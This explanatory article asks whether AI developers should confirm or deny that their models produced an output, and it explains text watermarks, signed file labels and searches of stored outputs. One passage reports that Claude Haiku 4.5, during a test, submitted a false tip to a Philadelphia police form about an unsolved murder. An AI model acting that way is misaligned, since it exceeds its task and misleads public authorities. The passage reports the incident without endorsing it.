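# Should AI developers be obliged to confirm or deny whether their model produced a given output?

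## What it means for a developer to confirm or deny an output

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video and computer code. Most of their output looks or reads like a person's work, and it often ends up far from the program that made it. Someone who comes across such an item can ask a model's developer whether the model produced it. Since 2023, researchers and lawmakers have debated whether the developer should have to answer.

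A company or group that builds a model and offers it to others is usually called a developer. Examples are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An output is anything a model produces, including an action such as filling in a form on a website.

### Four cases

A teacher suspects that a chatbot wrote a student's essay, and the student denies it. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* that the teacher needs to know because teachers read an essay as evidence of how closely the student has engaged with a subject, and a chatbot's essay gives no such evidence. An employer has a similar interest in knowing whether a chatbot wrote a contractor's report, as does a social media moderator who wonders whether a post belongs to a coordinated campaign.

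In the case of the disputed recording, a public figure faces an embarrassing but genuine recording and says that AI made it. *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, 2026) describes a surveillance video of Randy Fine, a Republican congressman from Florida, going through a voter's mailbox. His office confirmed that the video showed him, but Fine later told a reporter, "It might have been an AI video." Researchers call the benefit that politicians gain from such remarks the liar's dividend. In an experiment, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that participants rated a politician's leadership ability higher when he falsely called a genuine video a deepfake, because more of them then believed the video was fake. A credible statement about the recording's origin would counter that belief.

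Often, though, outsiders don't know whether the recording is genuine. Goodwin focuses on a 25-second clip in which a voice, supposedly Michigan state senator Jeremy Moss's, says the whole purpose of his campaign is to secure American support for Israel. Moss called the clip manipulated or fabricated. Forensic specialists found no sign of AI in it but could not establish who was speaking.

For the third case, suppose a woman finds an unsigned text online that falsely accuses her of stealing from her employer. The prose is fluent and dozens of variants appear within a day, so she suspects a chatbot. She wants the texts to stop, and she wants to know who is behind them. Whether a chatbot wrote them matters to her mainly because it could help her find that out.

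No human wrote the police tip. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was taking a test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips, and the model filled in the form to indicate that it might have information about an unsolved killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and then found it in their spam.

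### Why ordinary text keeps no record of its origin

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) that token xₜ comes next given all the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of an unfinished sentence that calls the day's weather cold and needs a second adjective. Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, while "sugary" would make no sense. Suppose, for illustration, that "overcast" has a probability of 0.40 and "grey" has 0.35. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.40, the sentence continues with "overcast". If it is between 0.40 and 0.75, the next word is "grey",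 and if it is higher, some other word is used. A page of prose contains hundreds of such draws.

The reader receives only a string of characters, without the probabilities and random numbers used to generate it, and a person could have typed the same string. As Srinivasan (2024) writes of text in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, "what you read is all there is." Pictures and sound leave more room for tiny imperfections that a machine can detect.

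The random draws also mean that a chatbot will write a different essay each time it is given the same question. If a teacher tries the question on the chatbot and the result doesn't match a student's essay, the student may still have used it.

Commercial AI detectors try to identify AI writing from the text alone by looking for typical phrasing, but they make harmful mistakes. OpenAI once trained such a detector, and it labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-written. In *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?*, OpenAI also mentions signs that such a tool could disproportionately affect students who learned English as a second language. Knott and colleagues expect detection from the text alone to get harder as models improve, because better models leave fewer patterns that distinguish their prose from a person's. They conclude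 that reliable detection depends on preparing the model for it in advance.

The question goes to developers because they control how the text is generated, so they can do two things that outsiders cannot. They can use a secret key to determine some of the model's random choices, which leaves a hidden pattern in the text, or they can store a copy of what the model wrote.

### Detection, attribution, identity and blame

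People who ask "was this AI?" may want to know whether the output is synthetic (detection), which developer's model produced it (attribution), which user requested it, or who is to blame. A 2024 case raised all four questions. Shortly before that year's New Hampshire primary, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Detection established that the voice was synthetic. Pindrop Security, a voice-fraud detection company, went further and traced the audio to the technology of one developer, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Fortune (2024) reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, that ElevenLabs then identified the user and suspended the account. As for blame, Goodwin notes that the political consultant who had paid for the call was fined $6 million.

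Each step needed different information. Pindrop could work from the audio, but finding the account required ElevenLabs' customer records. Deciding who should pay required facts about who had ordered the call and why, which no software company holds.

Full attribution means establishing that a particular developer's model produced or altered an item. It is the only one of the four that a developer's yes or no settles directly, but it is more useful in some cases than in others. The teacher wants to know whether any AI wrote the essay, and OpenAI can answer only for its own models. Srinivasan points out that someone in the teacher's position would have to try one developer's tool after another and could still miss the right one. Even a yes wouldn't show that the student cheated, since the student may have written the essay and used a chatbot only to correct the grammar. The woman in the defamation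 case wants to know who the user was, and attribution helps because she learns which company might hold the account records. In the police case, the user turned out to be the developer itself.

Developers can also build a system that answers only one of these questions. Anthropic writes that its text watermark, a hidden pattern, contains nothing that would link the text to a user or an organisation, and that finding the watermark does not change who is legally responsible for the text.

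### Confirm, deny, or no match

A developer that replies can give one of three answers. It can confirm that its model was involved in making the item, deny that its model was involved, or report no match, which means that it looked and found no sign of involvement.

To deny that its model produced an item, a developer must know about everything the model has produced, or at least everything that could have become that item. A report of no match therefore falls short of a denial, though people easily mistake it for one. For example, the free public tool behind Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* looks in a file for a small signed note that Claude attaches to the images and other files it produces. If the tool finds the note, it gives a cautious confirmation that Claude "may have made or processed the file". Failing to find the note is only weak evidence that Claude didn't make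 the file, because taking a screenshot of an image is enough to lose the note, as Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns.

The Moss clip shows how hard it can be to tell which answer a developer has given. An investigator who examined the recording relayed a statement from ElevenLabs that its tool had not made the clip. This reads as a denial, but if the company searched an incomplete store of audio and found nothing, the accurate answer was "no match". Goodwin reports the statement but not the method behind it, so a reader cannot tell which answer the company's evidence supported. Even a well-founded denial from ElevenLabs would not rule out other voice generators.

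Two numbers describe how far to trust any detector, meaning here a tool that checks an item for a developer's mark or for a match in its records:

- The false positive rate is the share of items the model did not make that the detector wrongly attributes to it.
- The detection rate is the share of items the model did make that the detector finds.

"Items the model did not make" includes other models' output as well as human writing. If a detector for Claude flags an essay that ChatGPT wrote, that is also a false positive, and it could matter a great deal to a court deciding which company to hold liable.

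Neither rate is very informative without the other, because a developer can raise the detection rate by accepting weaker evidence as a match, which also raises the false positive rate. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1 percent false positive rate would be low enough for education. That rate would produce about 30 false accusations a year at a school that collects 3,000 honest essays.

### Asking the chatbot itself

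The easiest way to find out whether a chatbot wrote a text seems to be to paste it in and ask. In May 2023 an agriculture instructor at Texas A&M University-Commerce did this with his students' final written assignments. NBC DFW's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments* reports, citing a Reddit post, that ChatGPT answered yes and that he told the whole class they would receive an incomplete grade.

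A harsher version of the story spread, as in Rolling Stone's *Professor Flunks All His Students* (2023). Texas A&M University-Commerce denied that anyone had failed the class or missed graduation over the matter. It said that it had cleared several students, that one had admitted using ChatGPT, and that several others had chosen to write a new assignment. The instructor later reversed his position, according to KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023).

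His method could not have worked. ChatGPT generated its reply the same way it generates any other text, by computing which tokens were likely to follow the essay and the question, then drawing from them. It did not consult a record of what it had written for other people. "Yes, I wrote this" and "No, I did not" are both plausible continuations. OpenAI says such replies "are random and have no basis in fact."

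At Texas A&M University–Commerce, ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it had written the work, both for the student who admitted using it and for the students whom the university cleared. A test that always returns yes detects every real case, but its false positive rate is 100 percent.

The bot's reply is therefore not a statement by the developer, even though the developer's product generated it. If a company connected its chatbot to a real checking tool, the evidence would be the tool's result, which the chatbot would only be passing on.

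### Three different duties

An obligation to "confirm or deny" could mean different things. One version is a duty to build a checking tool that outsiders can use. Knott and colleagues proposed making this a legal condition of releasing a model to the public, and transparency rules have since turned parts of the idea into law. Those rules took effect in Europe and California in August 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. A tool can handle a great many queries at little cost per item, which is what schools need, but it can find only what the developer prepared it to find.

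A duty to answer a specific request requires more of the developer, which has to investigate a particular item, perhaps by searching stored outputs, and vouch for its answer. This suits cases like the disputed recording and the defamatory text, which involve few items and high stakes. ElevenLabs has shown that a company can give such an answer, at least when it chooses to. However, the work grows with every request, and having to investigate every suspicious essay in the country would overwhelm a company. Searching stored outputs can also mean searching what other customers wrote.

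The police tip calls for a different duty, to report without being asked. The Philadelphia police had no idea that an AI had written to them, so they had no reason to consult a tool or ask anyone. A tool probably wouldn't have helped anyway, since Anthropic announced its text watermark only in mid-August, four weeks after the tip.

Such a duty would also have to specify who receives the report. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the company notified each government agency involved in the cases it describes. The company left the affected organisations unnamed in the public version, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The duty can also cover only what the developer can observe. Anthropic could trace the tip because the model was running in Anthropic's own test, but a developer whose chatbot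 writes an essay has no way of knowing that a student later handed it in.

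## Marks placed in the output: text watermarks and signed file labels

Developers usually make a model's text recognisable with a watermark, a hidden pattern made by using a secret key to steer the model's word choices. The pattern lies in the words themselves, not in invisible characters or odd spacing, so it survives when someone copies the text into an email or a school essay.

Researchers have developed two main ways to watermark text. One raises the probability of words on a secret, constantly changing list. The other, which Google and Anthropic use, controls the random numbers that determine which word the software picks, without changing the probabilities.

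### A secret list of favoured words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, begin with a strict version that is easy to analyse. Before each new token, the software runs the previous token through a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any input into a random-looking number. That number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary (often 50,000 tokens or more) into a green half and a red half. The model may write only green tokens. The split depends on the previous token, so a word that is red after "and" may be green after "but".

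A person who writes without knowing the lists chooses a green token about half the time. The chance that they write 16 green tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536, so in principle a single sentence could be enough to identify the model's output.

The strict version damages the text, though. After "Barack" the next token is almost always "Obama", and if "Obama" is red, the model has to write something else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore make green tokens more likely instead of banning red ones. A language model computes a raw score for every token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The software adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, which has the same effect as multiplying that token's probability by e^δ and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1.

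In the earlier sentence about the cold weather, "overcast" has a probability of 0.40 and "grey" has 0.35. Suppose that "grey" is green, "overcast" is red, and the remaining 0.25 is split evenly between green and red words. With δ = 2, the multiplier is about 7.4, so the probability of "grey" rises to 0.64 and that of "overcast" falls to 0.10. Suppose instead that "Obama" has a probability of 0.999 after "Barack" and is red. The same nudge lowers it only to about 0.996. The nudge therefore has a large effect where several words would do and almost none where only one fits.

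Checking a text requires neither the model nor the prompt. The detector goes through the text, redraws the two lists at every position and counts the green tokens. Let T be the number of tokens in the text, g the share of the vocabulary that is green, and G the number of green tokens that the detector finds. An ordinary writer produces about gT green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(Tg(1 − g)). The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds that expectation:

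z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens. Ordinary writing would average 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24. It would score that high by luck about once in 90,000 passages. A 50-token passage with the same 65 percent share of green tokens has a z of only 2.12, which ordinary writing would reach by luck about once in 60 passages. At that share, z equals 0.3√T, where T is the number of tokens, so reaching a z of 4 takes about 180 tokens, or a long paragraph.

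Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They had OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, write about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, starting from news articles, with g = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector found 98.4 percent of them. In most of the passages it missed, the model had few plausible next words to choose from, typically because it was repeating a human text from its training data. The detector found all of the 375 passages in which the model had the most choice.

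The group also proved a lower bound on the signal that rises with that freedom. With these settings, the expected number of green tokens in a 200-token passage is at least 176 × S, where S is the average over all positions of Σ pₖ / (1 + 0.76pₖ) and pₖ is the probability of the k-th token in the vocabulary. If one token has a probability of 1 at every position, S is 0.57 and the bound is 100 green tokens, the number expected in text written by a person. If thousands of tokens are equally likely, S is close to 1 and the bound is close to 176. The passages in the experiment had an average S of 0.807, which gives a bound of about 142.

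Repetition can make human writing look watermarked. The same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so if "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name forty times collects forty green tokens. To prevent this, the detector can count each pair only once. The software can also base the lists on several preceding tokens instead of one, as in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), because longer sequences seldom recur. The drawback is that changing one word then alters the lists at more of the positions after it.

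In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme, a developer can either publish the rule, which lets anyone run the detector, or mix a secret key into the hash and run the detector itself. Publishing the rule also helps people who want to remove or forge the mark.

### Changing only the source of randomness

A green list changes what the model is likely to write, and a company that sells a model may not want to accept even a small loss of quality. In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin then on leave at OpenAI, realised that a watermark can leave the model's probabilities unchanged. The software already uses a random number to choose each token. It can generate these numbers with a secret key, so that they look random to anyone without the key but the holder can compute them again.

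Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is as unpredictable as before, but someone who knows pi and later sees the list of moves can work out where they came from.

Aaronson explained his rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). For every candidate token i, the software feeds the last few tokens, the candidate itself and the secret key into a function that returns a number rᵢ between 0 and 1. The model supplies the token's probability pᵢ as usual. The software then picks the token for which

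rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

is largest. Suppose that "overcast" has p = 0.40 and r = 0.70, and that "grey" has p = 0.35 and r = 0.80. The rule gives 0.70^2.5 = 0.41 for "overcast" and 0.80^2.86 = 0.53 for "grey", so "grey" wins. An absurd word such as "sugary", with a probability of perhaps 1 in 10,000, would need an r above 0.9999 to beat it.

To anyone without the key, this rule is indistinguishable from ordinary sampling, because it chooses token i with probability exactly pᵢ. Picking the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then −ln(rᵢ)/pᵢ has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that happens at rate pᵢ. Among several such events, the chance that event i happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the token probabilities, which add up to 1, so that chance is pᵢ.

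The detector has only the text. It cannot recover the probabilities, since it doesn't know the prompt, but with the key it can recompute the r of every token that appears. It then adds up a score:

score = Σ ln(1 / (1 − r))

In ordinary writing the r values are spread evenly, and each token adds 1 to the score on average. In watermarked text the chosen tokens tend to have an r close to 1, so they add more, by an amount that depends on how many alternatives the model had. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 1.5 on average, and one with a probability of one quarter adds about 2.08. A token with a probability of 1 adds 1, the same as in human writing. A 200-token watermarked text in which the model always had two equally likely options therefore scores about 300, while a human text of that length scores about 200, with a standard deviation of 14.

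Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows in proportion to log(1/α) / h², where α is the error rate the developer will tolerate and h is the average entropy per token, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. Halving the entropy quadruples the required length, while cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it. Some text has almost no entropy. After "The ball rolls down the", the model gave "hill" a probability of more than 99 percent, and a list of prime numbers leaves nothing to vary except perhaps the spacing. A green list can get more signal out of such text if the developer raises δ and accepts worse prose, but Aaronson's rule doesn't allow this.

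Aaronson, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, reported that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype, and that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. The prototype worked on sequences of five tokens, a length Aaronson chose as a compromise because shorter sequences are more likely to survive when someone changes a few words, while longer ones make the pattern harder to notice.

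The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same r values, so a watermarked chatbot tends to give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random choices, which weakens the watermark.

OpenAI never put the prototype into its products, according to Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he wrote up in late 2025. He said that Google had built something "extremely similar" into its Gemini models.

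### The tournament in SynthID-Text

In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Nature, 2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their system, SynthID-Text. It keeps Aaronson's principle but replaces his formula with a knockout tournament between candidate words.

At each position, the software hashes the last four tokens together with the secret key. The hash determines one scoring function for each round of the tournament, and each function gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key. With three rounds, the software draws 2³ = 8 candidates according to the model's ordinary probabilities, so a likely token may be drawn several times. It then pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round advances, and ties are broken at random.

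Suppose that the eight draws are "overcast" three times, "grey" three times and "windy" twice, and that the key produces these scores:

| Round | overcast | grey | windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the first-round pairs are overcast–grey, overcast–overcast, grey–windy and grey–windy, the winners are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "grey". In the second round "overcast" beats one "grey", and the other two "grey" entries meet, so "grey" also goes through. In the final "grey" beats "overcast" and becomes the next word of the text.

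The winner's scores across the three rounds were 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. That is the signal. The detector recomputes the scores of every token in a text and averages them:

score = (1 / mT) Σ gₗ(xₜ)

where m is the number of rounds, T the number of tokens, and gₗ(xₜ) the score of token t in round l. Ordinary text averages 0.5, and watermarked text averages more. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. A 200-token passage then contains 6,000 of these coin flips, so the average of an ordinary passage stays within about 0.0065 of 0.5, and a score of 0.52 already stands out by three standard deviations. Thirty rounds would need more than a billion candidates for each word. In practice the software gets the same result from a calculation on the whole list of probabilities. On one of Google's open models, this added 0.57 percent to the time per token.

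The tournament preserves the model's probabilities, on average, as long as each match has exactly two candidates. Both are random draws from the model's distribution. Averaged over the key's coin flips, each is equally likely to win, so the winner is also a random draw from that distribution. With three or more candidates in a match, words that entered several times share a score, which breaks the symmetry. Google's researchers offer these larger matches as an optional setting that strengthens the watermark but loses some quality.

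The software also skips the watermark and samples normally wherever the same four tokens have come up earlier in the response. Otherwise, the watermark would push the text towards the same continuation each time and could cause loops.

To test whether users notice the watermark, Google sent a random fraction of queries to its Gemini chatbot to a watermarked model and an equal number to the ordinary one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed nearly 20 million responses. The watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01 percent higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02 percent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. The ratings alone are weak evidence, because few users would notice a subtle loss of accuracy and report it. A smaller controlled study supports them, however. Raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by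 side and had no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other criteria.

Those experiments measured quality. To measure detection, the team compared the tournament with Aaronson's rule on several small open models. At a false positive rate of 1 percent and with texts of equal length, the tournament detected more of the watermarked texts, and its lead was greatest where the model had few likely next words.

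That matters because, as Dathathri and colleagues point out, larger and more advanced models are usually more certain of the next token, and training on human ratings can reduce the variety further. Results from a small 2022 model like OPT-1.3B therefore tend to overstate how well a watermark works on a current one. Watermarks thus have a milder form of the problem that Knott and colleagues expect for detection from the text alone.

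### Claude's watermark

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark therefore leaves the probabilities of Claude's words unchanged, unlike a green list. Anthropic has said little about its settings. Raschka writes in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that the key is combined with the four previous words, but four is the number in the Nature paper on SynthID-Text, and Anthropic mentions only "a few words that come before".

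The company describes several kinds of text where the mark is weak, all because they leave few word choices in which to place it. Short passages contain too few choices overall, and factual passages contain fewer per sentence. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…" Computer code has to be exact, so the mark can be placed mostly in the comments that programmers write for each other.

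Whether a person's own writing ends up watermarked depends on the task. If a student asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation of an essay, nearly all the words remain the student's, and there may be too few corrections for a detector to register. If another student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the English version, so the whole text carries the watermark. The second student did more of the thinking than many who would escape detection, but the detector can't measure that.

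As of early December 2026, Anthropic listed nineteen Claude models whose text carries the watermark, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, both in its own products and on the API, which other companies use to build on Claude. Nearly all the listed models also carry it when customers use them through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

Six of the nineteen models may lack a reliable watermark when a customer changes temperature, top_p or top_k from the default: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. These settings control how strongly the software prefers the most likely tokens and how many unlikely ones it excludes. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, which leaves no choice for a watermark to use. But this can't fully explain the gap, because Dathathri and colleagues state that SynthID-Text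 works at any temperature above zero and whenever at least two candidate tokens remain. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the gap. Someone who builds a product on Haiku 4.5 and adjusts the temperature may be publishing unmarked text without meaning to.

Watermarks also cannot identify text generated before a model was watermarked, because they cannot be added afterwards. Desyatirikov's *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic still listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as unmarked on 23 September and had changed both entries by 8 November.

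Desyatirikov, a researcher at ITMO University in St Petersburg, also tested whether an outsider without the key can confirm that Claude has a watermark at all. He had a model write a sentence containing a number and then pick one of four fruits. If the output is watermarked, the same digits just before the choice should tilt it in the same direction across many different sentences.

The first ten versions of this test found no effect on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was marked. A redesigned test, using forty-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit, found one. The probability of the preferred fruit varied by up to 0.57 with that digit on Fable 5.1, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 on the two models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. But Fable 5.1 refused 44 percent of the requests, and the refusals clustered on particular digits. That broke the rules Desyatirikov had set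 in advance, so he called the result inconclusive. After Anthropic added the watermark to the other two models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, with no refusals.

This is decent evidence that Anthropic does what it says, but not proof, because Desyatirikov also measured a range of 0.59 on an open-weight model with no watermark, whose choices happened to depend on the final digit. For now, outsiders who want to know whether a given Claude model marks its text have to rely mainly on Anthropic's own list.

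### Which other developers mark text

Google was the first to mark text at scale. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in May 2024 that it was extending SynthID to text, and by October the watermark was running in the Gemini chatbot. Google has also released the code, so other developers can add the same kind of mark to their own models with their own keys.

OpenAI did not set out its plans for watermarking text until 5 October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The document responds to the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, reports that OpenAI intended to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers worldwide can turn on the watermark for text they generate through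 OpenAI's API.

OpenAI calls its method textGrain. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), relaying a report in The Verge, quotes OpenAI's finding that textGrain "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 percent of unedited 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 percent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4 percent at a far stricter threshold, but they used a small model with a lot of freedom in its wording and a method that can change the probabilities.

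Anthropic watermarks text everywhere because it doesn't yet have a dependable way to limit the watermark to one region, while OpenAI plans to start with users in the EU. A teacher in Ohio who suspects that a student used ChatGPT would therefore be looking for a watermark that the text never had, while a teacher in Lyon might find one. A result of "no match" would be some evidence against ChatGPT use in Lyon, but not in Ohio.

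Some developers mark images but not text. In August 2026, InfoQ (2026) described Meta's marking as applying to images, with watermarks in the picture and signed labels in the file. Google was already marking both images and text.

Even if every large company adopted a text watermark, there would be no single test for AI writing. Each developer would have its own key and possibly its own method, so one developer's detector could not recognise text from another's model. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that text watermarking depends on coordination between the companies that run the models and is hard to enforce for models that anyone can download.

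### Signed labels on files

A file containing a picture, recording or document can also hold a note about its origin. The common standard for these notes is C2PA, named after the industry group that developed it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Companies often call it Content Credentials.

The software that makes the file writes a note of what it did, for instance that a certain program generated the image on a certain date. It adds a hash of the file's contents to the note, which serves as a fingerprint of the file. Then it signs the note with a private key that only the company holds and attaches it to the file's metadata, the part that stores information such as the date of a photograph.

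Anyone can check the label with a program that recomputes the file's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the note. The program also uses the company's public key to confirm that the signature is genuine, and checks whether the key belongs to a company on a trusted list. The fingerprints won't match if somebody has altered the file since it was signed, and the signature check fails if somebody has rewritten the note. The label either passes or fails, and the program doesn't estimate how likely it is that the company made the file. A false positive is practically impossible unless someone steals the private key or tricks the company's software into signing the wrong thing.

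A C2PA label also lets anyone verify its signature with a public key, while only the company can make the signature. A typical text watermark uses the same secret key for writing and checking, so developers keep the key to themselves. On AXRP, Aaronson said he did not know how to build a watermark with a private key for writing and a public key for checking.

Besides whether a model produced the content, a label can record who signed the information and how the content was created or edited. Camera manufacturers and makers of photo-editing software use the same standard. If the surveillance camera that filmed Randy Fine at the mailbox had signed its video, anyone could have checked the signature when he suggested that the video might be AI-generated. A valid signature would be stronger evidence that the video is real than an AI developer's failure to find its own mark in it.

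The label is weak because it is attached to the content rather than part of it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists things that can remove or break the metadata, including uploads and downloads, changes of file format, and resizing, all of which can happen without bad intentions. The label is of little use for plain text, because copying text out of a chat window leaves any metadata behind.

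### Watermarks in pictures and sound

For this reason, OpenAI has also put a SynthID watermark into images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API since May 2026, under a partnership with Google. The watermark supplements the C2PA labels that OpenAI began attaching in 2024. An image watermark consists of small pixel changes that people cannot see but a detector can recognise. Images have far more room for such changes than text, since a slightly different shade of grey in a cloud doesn't change what the picture shows. At the end of July, OpenAI extended the watermark to supported audio.

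The two marks fail in different circumstances. A screenshot copies the pixels but discards the metadata, so the watermark can survive when the label is lost. The label carries details that a watermark has little room for, such as who signed it and what they did to the picture. If a picture has both, a checker can read the details from the label and use the watermark as a backup. If only the watermark is left, the checker can establish at most that OpenAI's tools were involved.

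In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson thought a pixel-level watermark would be too easy to remove and hoped to build one into the picture's content instead. OpenAI is more confident in its pixel-level watermark, but claims only that such watermarks resist most modifications.

Anthropic doesn't report a comparable second mark for pictures. It relies only on the C2PA labels it attaches when Claude generates supported file types such as PNG or JPEG, so a screenshot of a labelled picture has no mark from Anthropic. Anthropic adds the label only where Claude produces the file itself, so output from cloud platforms that offer Claude without its file features doesn't have one.

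### What the public checkers report

OpenAI has a web page where anyone can upload an image or, since July, an audio file to check it for both kinds of mark. If the tool finds one, it reports that the file came from OpenAI's tools and names the signal, for example a SynthID watermark together with Content Credentials. If it finds neither, it gives no definitive conclusion, because someone may have stripped the marks. The tool covers only OpenAI's output. OpenAI also offers the check through its API, so a newsroom or social media platform can build it into its own systems.

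Anthropic's free checker reads only the signed label on files. The company offers its text detector only to certain kinds of organisation and to some business customers.

Google's published detector for SynthID-Text has three possible results: watermarked, not watermarked and uncertain. Whoever runs it can set two thresholds on the score. A developer who fears false accusations can require a very high score for "watermarked", which moves more texts into "uncertain". The "uncertain" result is useful for short texts, which may contain too little evidence for a reliable yes or no. But the detector only works for someone who has the watermark's key, so a teacher cannot download it and test an essay for Gemini's watermark.

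Like "no match", the label "not watermarked" can be misread to mean that no AI wrote the text. It means that the text lacks the pattern of one particular key. A detector for Gemini's watermark gives that result for an essay that ChatGPT wrote, and for one that Gemini wrote and a student then reworded.

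## Searching the developer's stored outputs

A developer that logs its model's outputs can check a disputed text by searching the log. This does not require a watermark (a hidden pattern in the text), so it does not change the model's wording. It also works for models that never had a watermark, provided the developer stored their outputs at the time.

### From exact copies to close matches

The smallest log contains only a hash of each output, the same kind of fingerprint that a signed label uses to show whether a file has changed. To check a text, the developer hashes it and looks for the same number in the list. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, about as much as a five-word phrase. But similar texts don't have similar hashes. If a student changes one comma in a chatbot's essay, or hands in only four of its five paragraphs, the new hash is completely different and the search finds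 nothing.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed a search that tolerates changes. The developer stores every output and indexes it, either by its words or by its meaning. When somebody submits a text, the software finds the stored output that resembles it most and gives the pair a similarity score, which is 1 for an exact copy. The tool answers yes if

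max sim(y, yᵢ) > T

where y is the submitted text, yᵢ runs over all the stored outputs, and T is a threshold that the developer chooses.

For the search by words, Krishna and colleagues used BM25, a standard search-engine formula that gives more weight to words rare in the log, so "harbour" counts for more than "and". After BM25 finds the best match, the software doubles the number of words the two texts share and divides by the total number of words in both. Suppose the log contains "The storm damaged the old harbour and sank three boats", and a student hands in "Three boats sank when the storm hit the old harbour". Each sentence has ten words and they share eight, so the score is 16/20, or 0.8. Someone who independently wrote "A fire damaged the old theatre and closed two shops" would share four words with the stored sentence and score 0.4.

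The search by meaning used P-SP, a model that turns each text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Different translations of the same paragraph of a novel scored 0.76 on average, while random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09.

To set the threshold T, the developer runs a sample of human writing through the search. If it accepts a false positive rate of 1 percent, it sets T at the score that only 1 percent of the human texts exceed.

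### How well the search finds reworded text

Krishna and colleagues focused on text that someone has reworded with another AI model, because rewording damages a watermark. They built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER that can change words and reorder sentences, and trained it on different English translations of the same novels. Then they had GPT2-XL and two other language models answer the same questions in about 300 tokens each, stored the answers, and had DIPPER paraphrase them.

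The search found every unedited answer. For the answers by GPT2-XL that DIPPER had changed most, these were the detection rates at a false positive rate of 1 percent:

| Contents of the log | Search by words (BM25) | Search by meaning (P-SP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers by GPT2-XL | 97.8% | 87.7% |
| 9,000 answers by all three models | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| 3,000 answers by GPT2-XL and 43,000 chatbot responses from a public collection | 97.5% | 84.8% |

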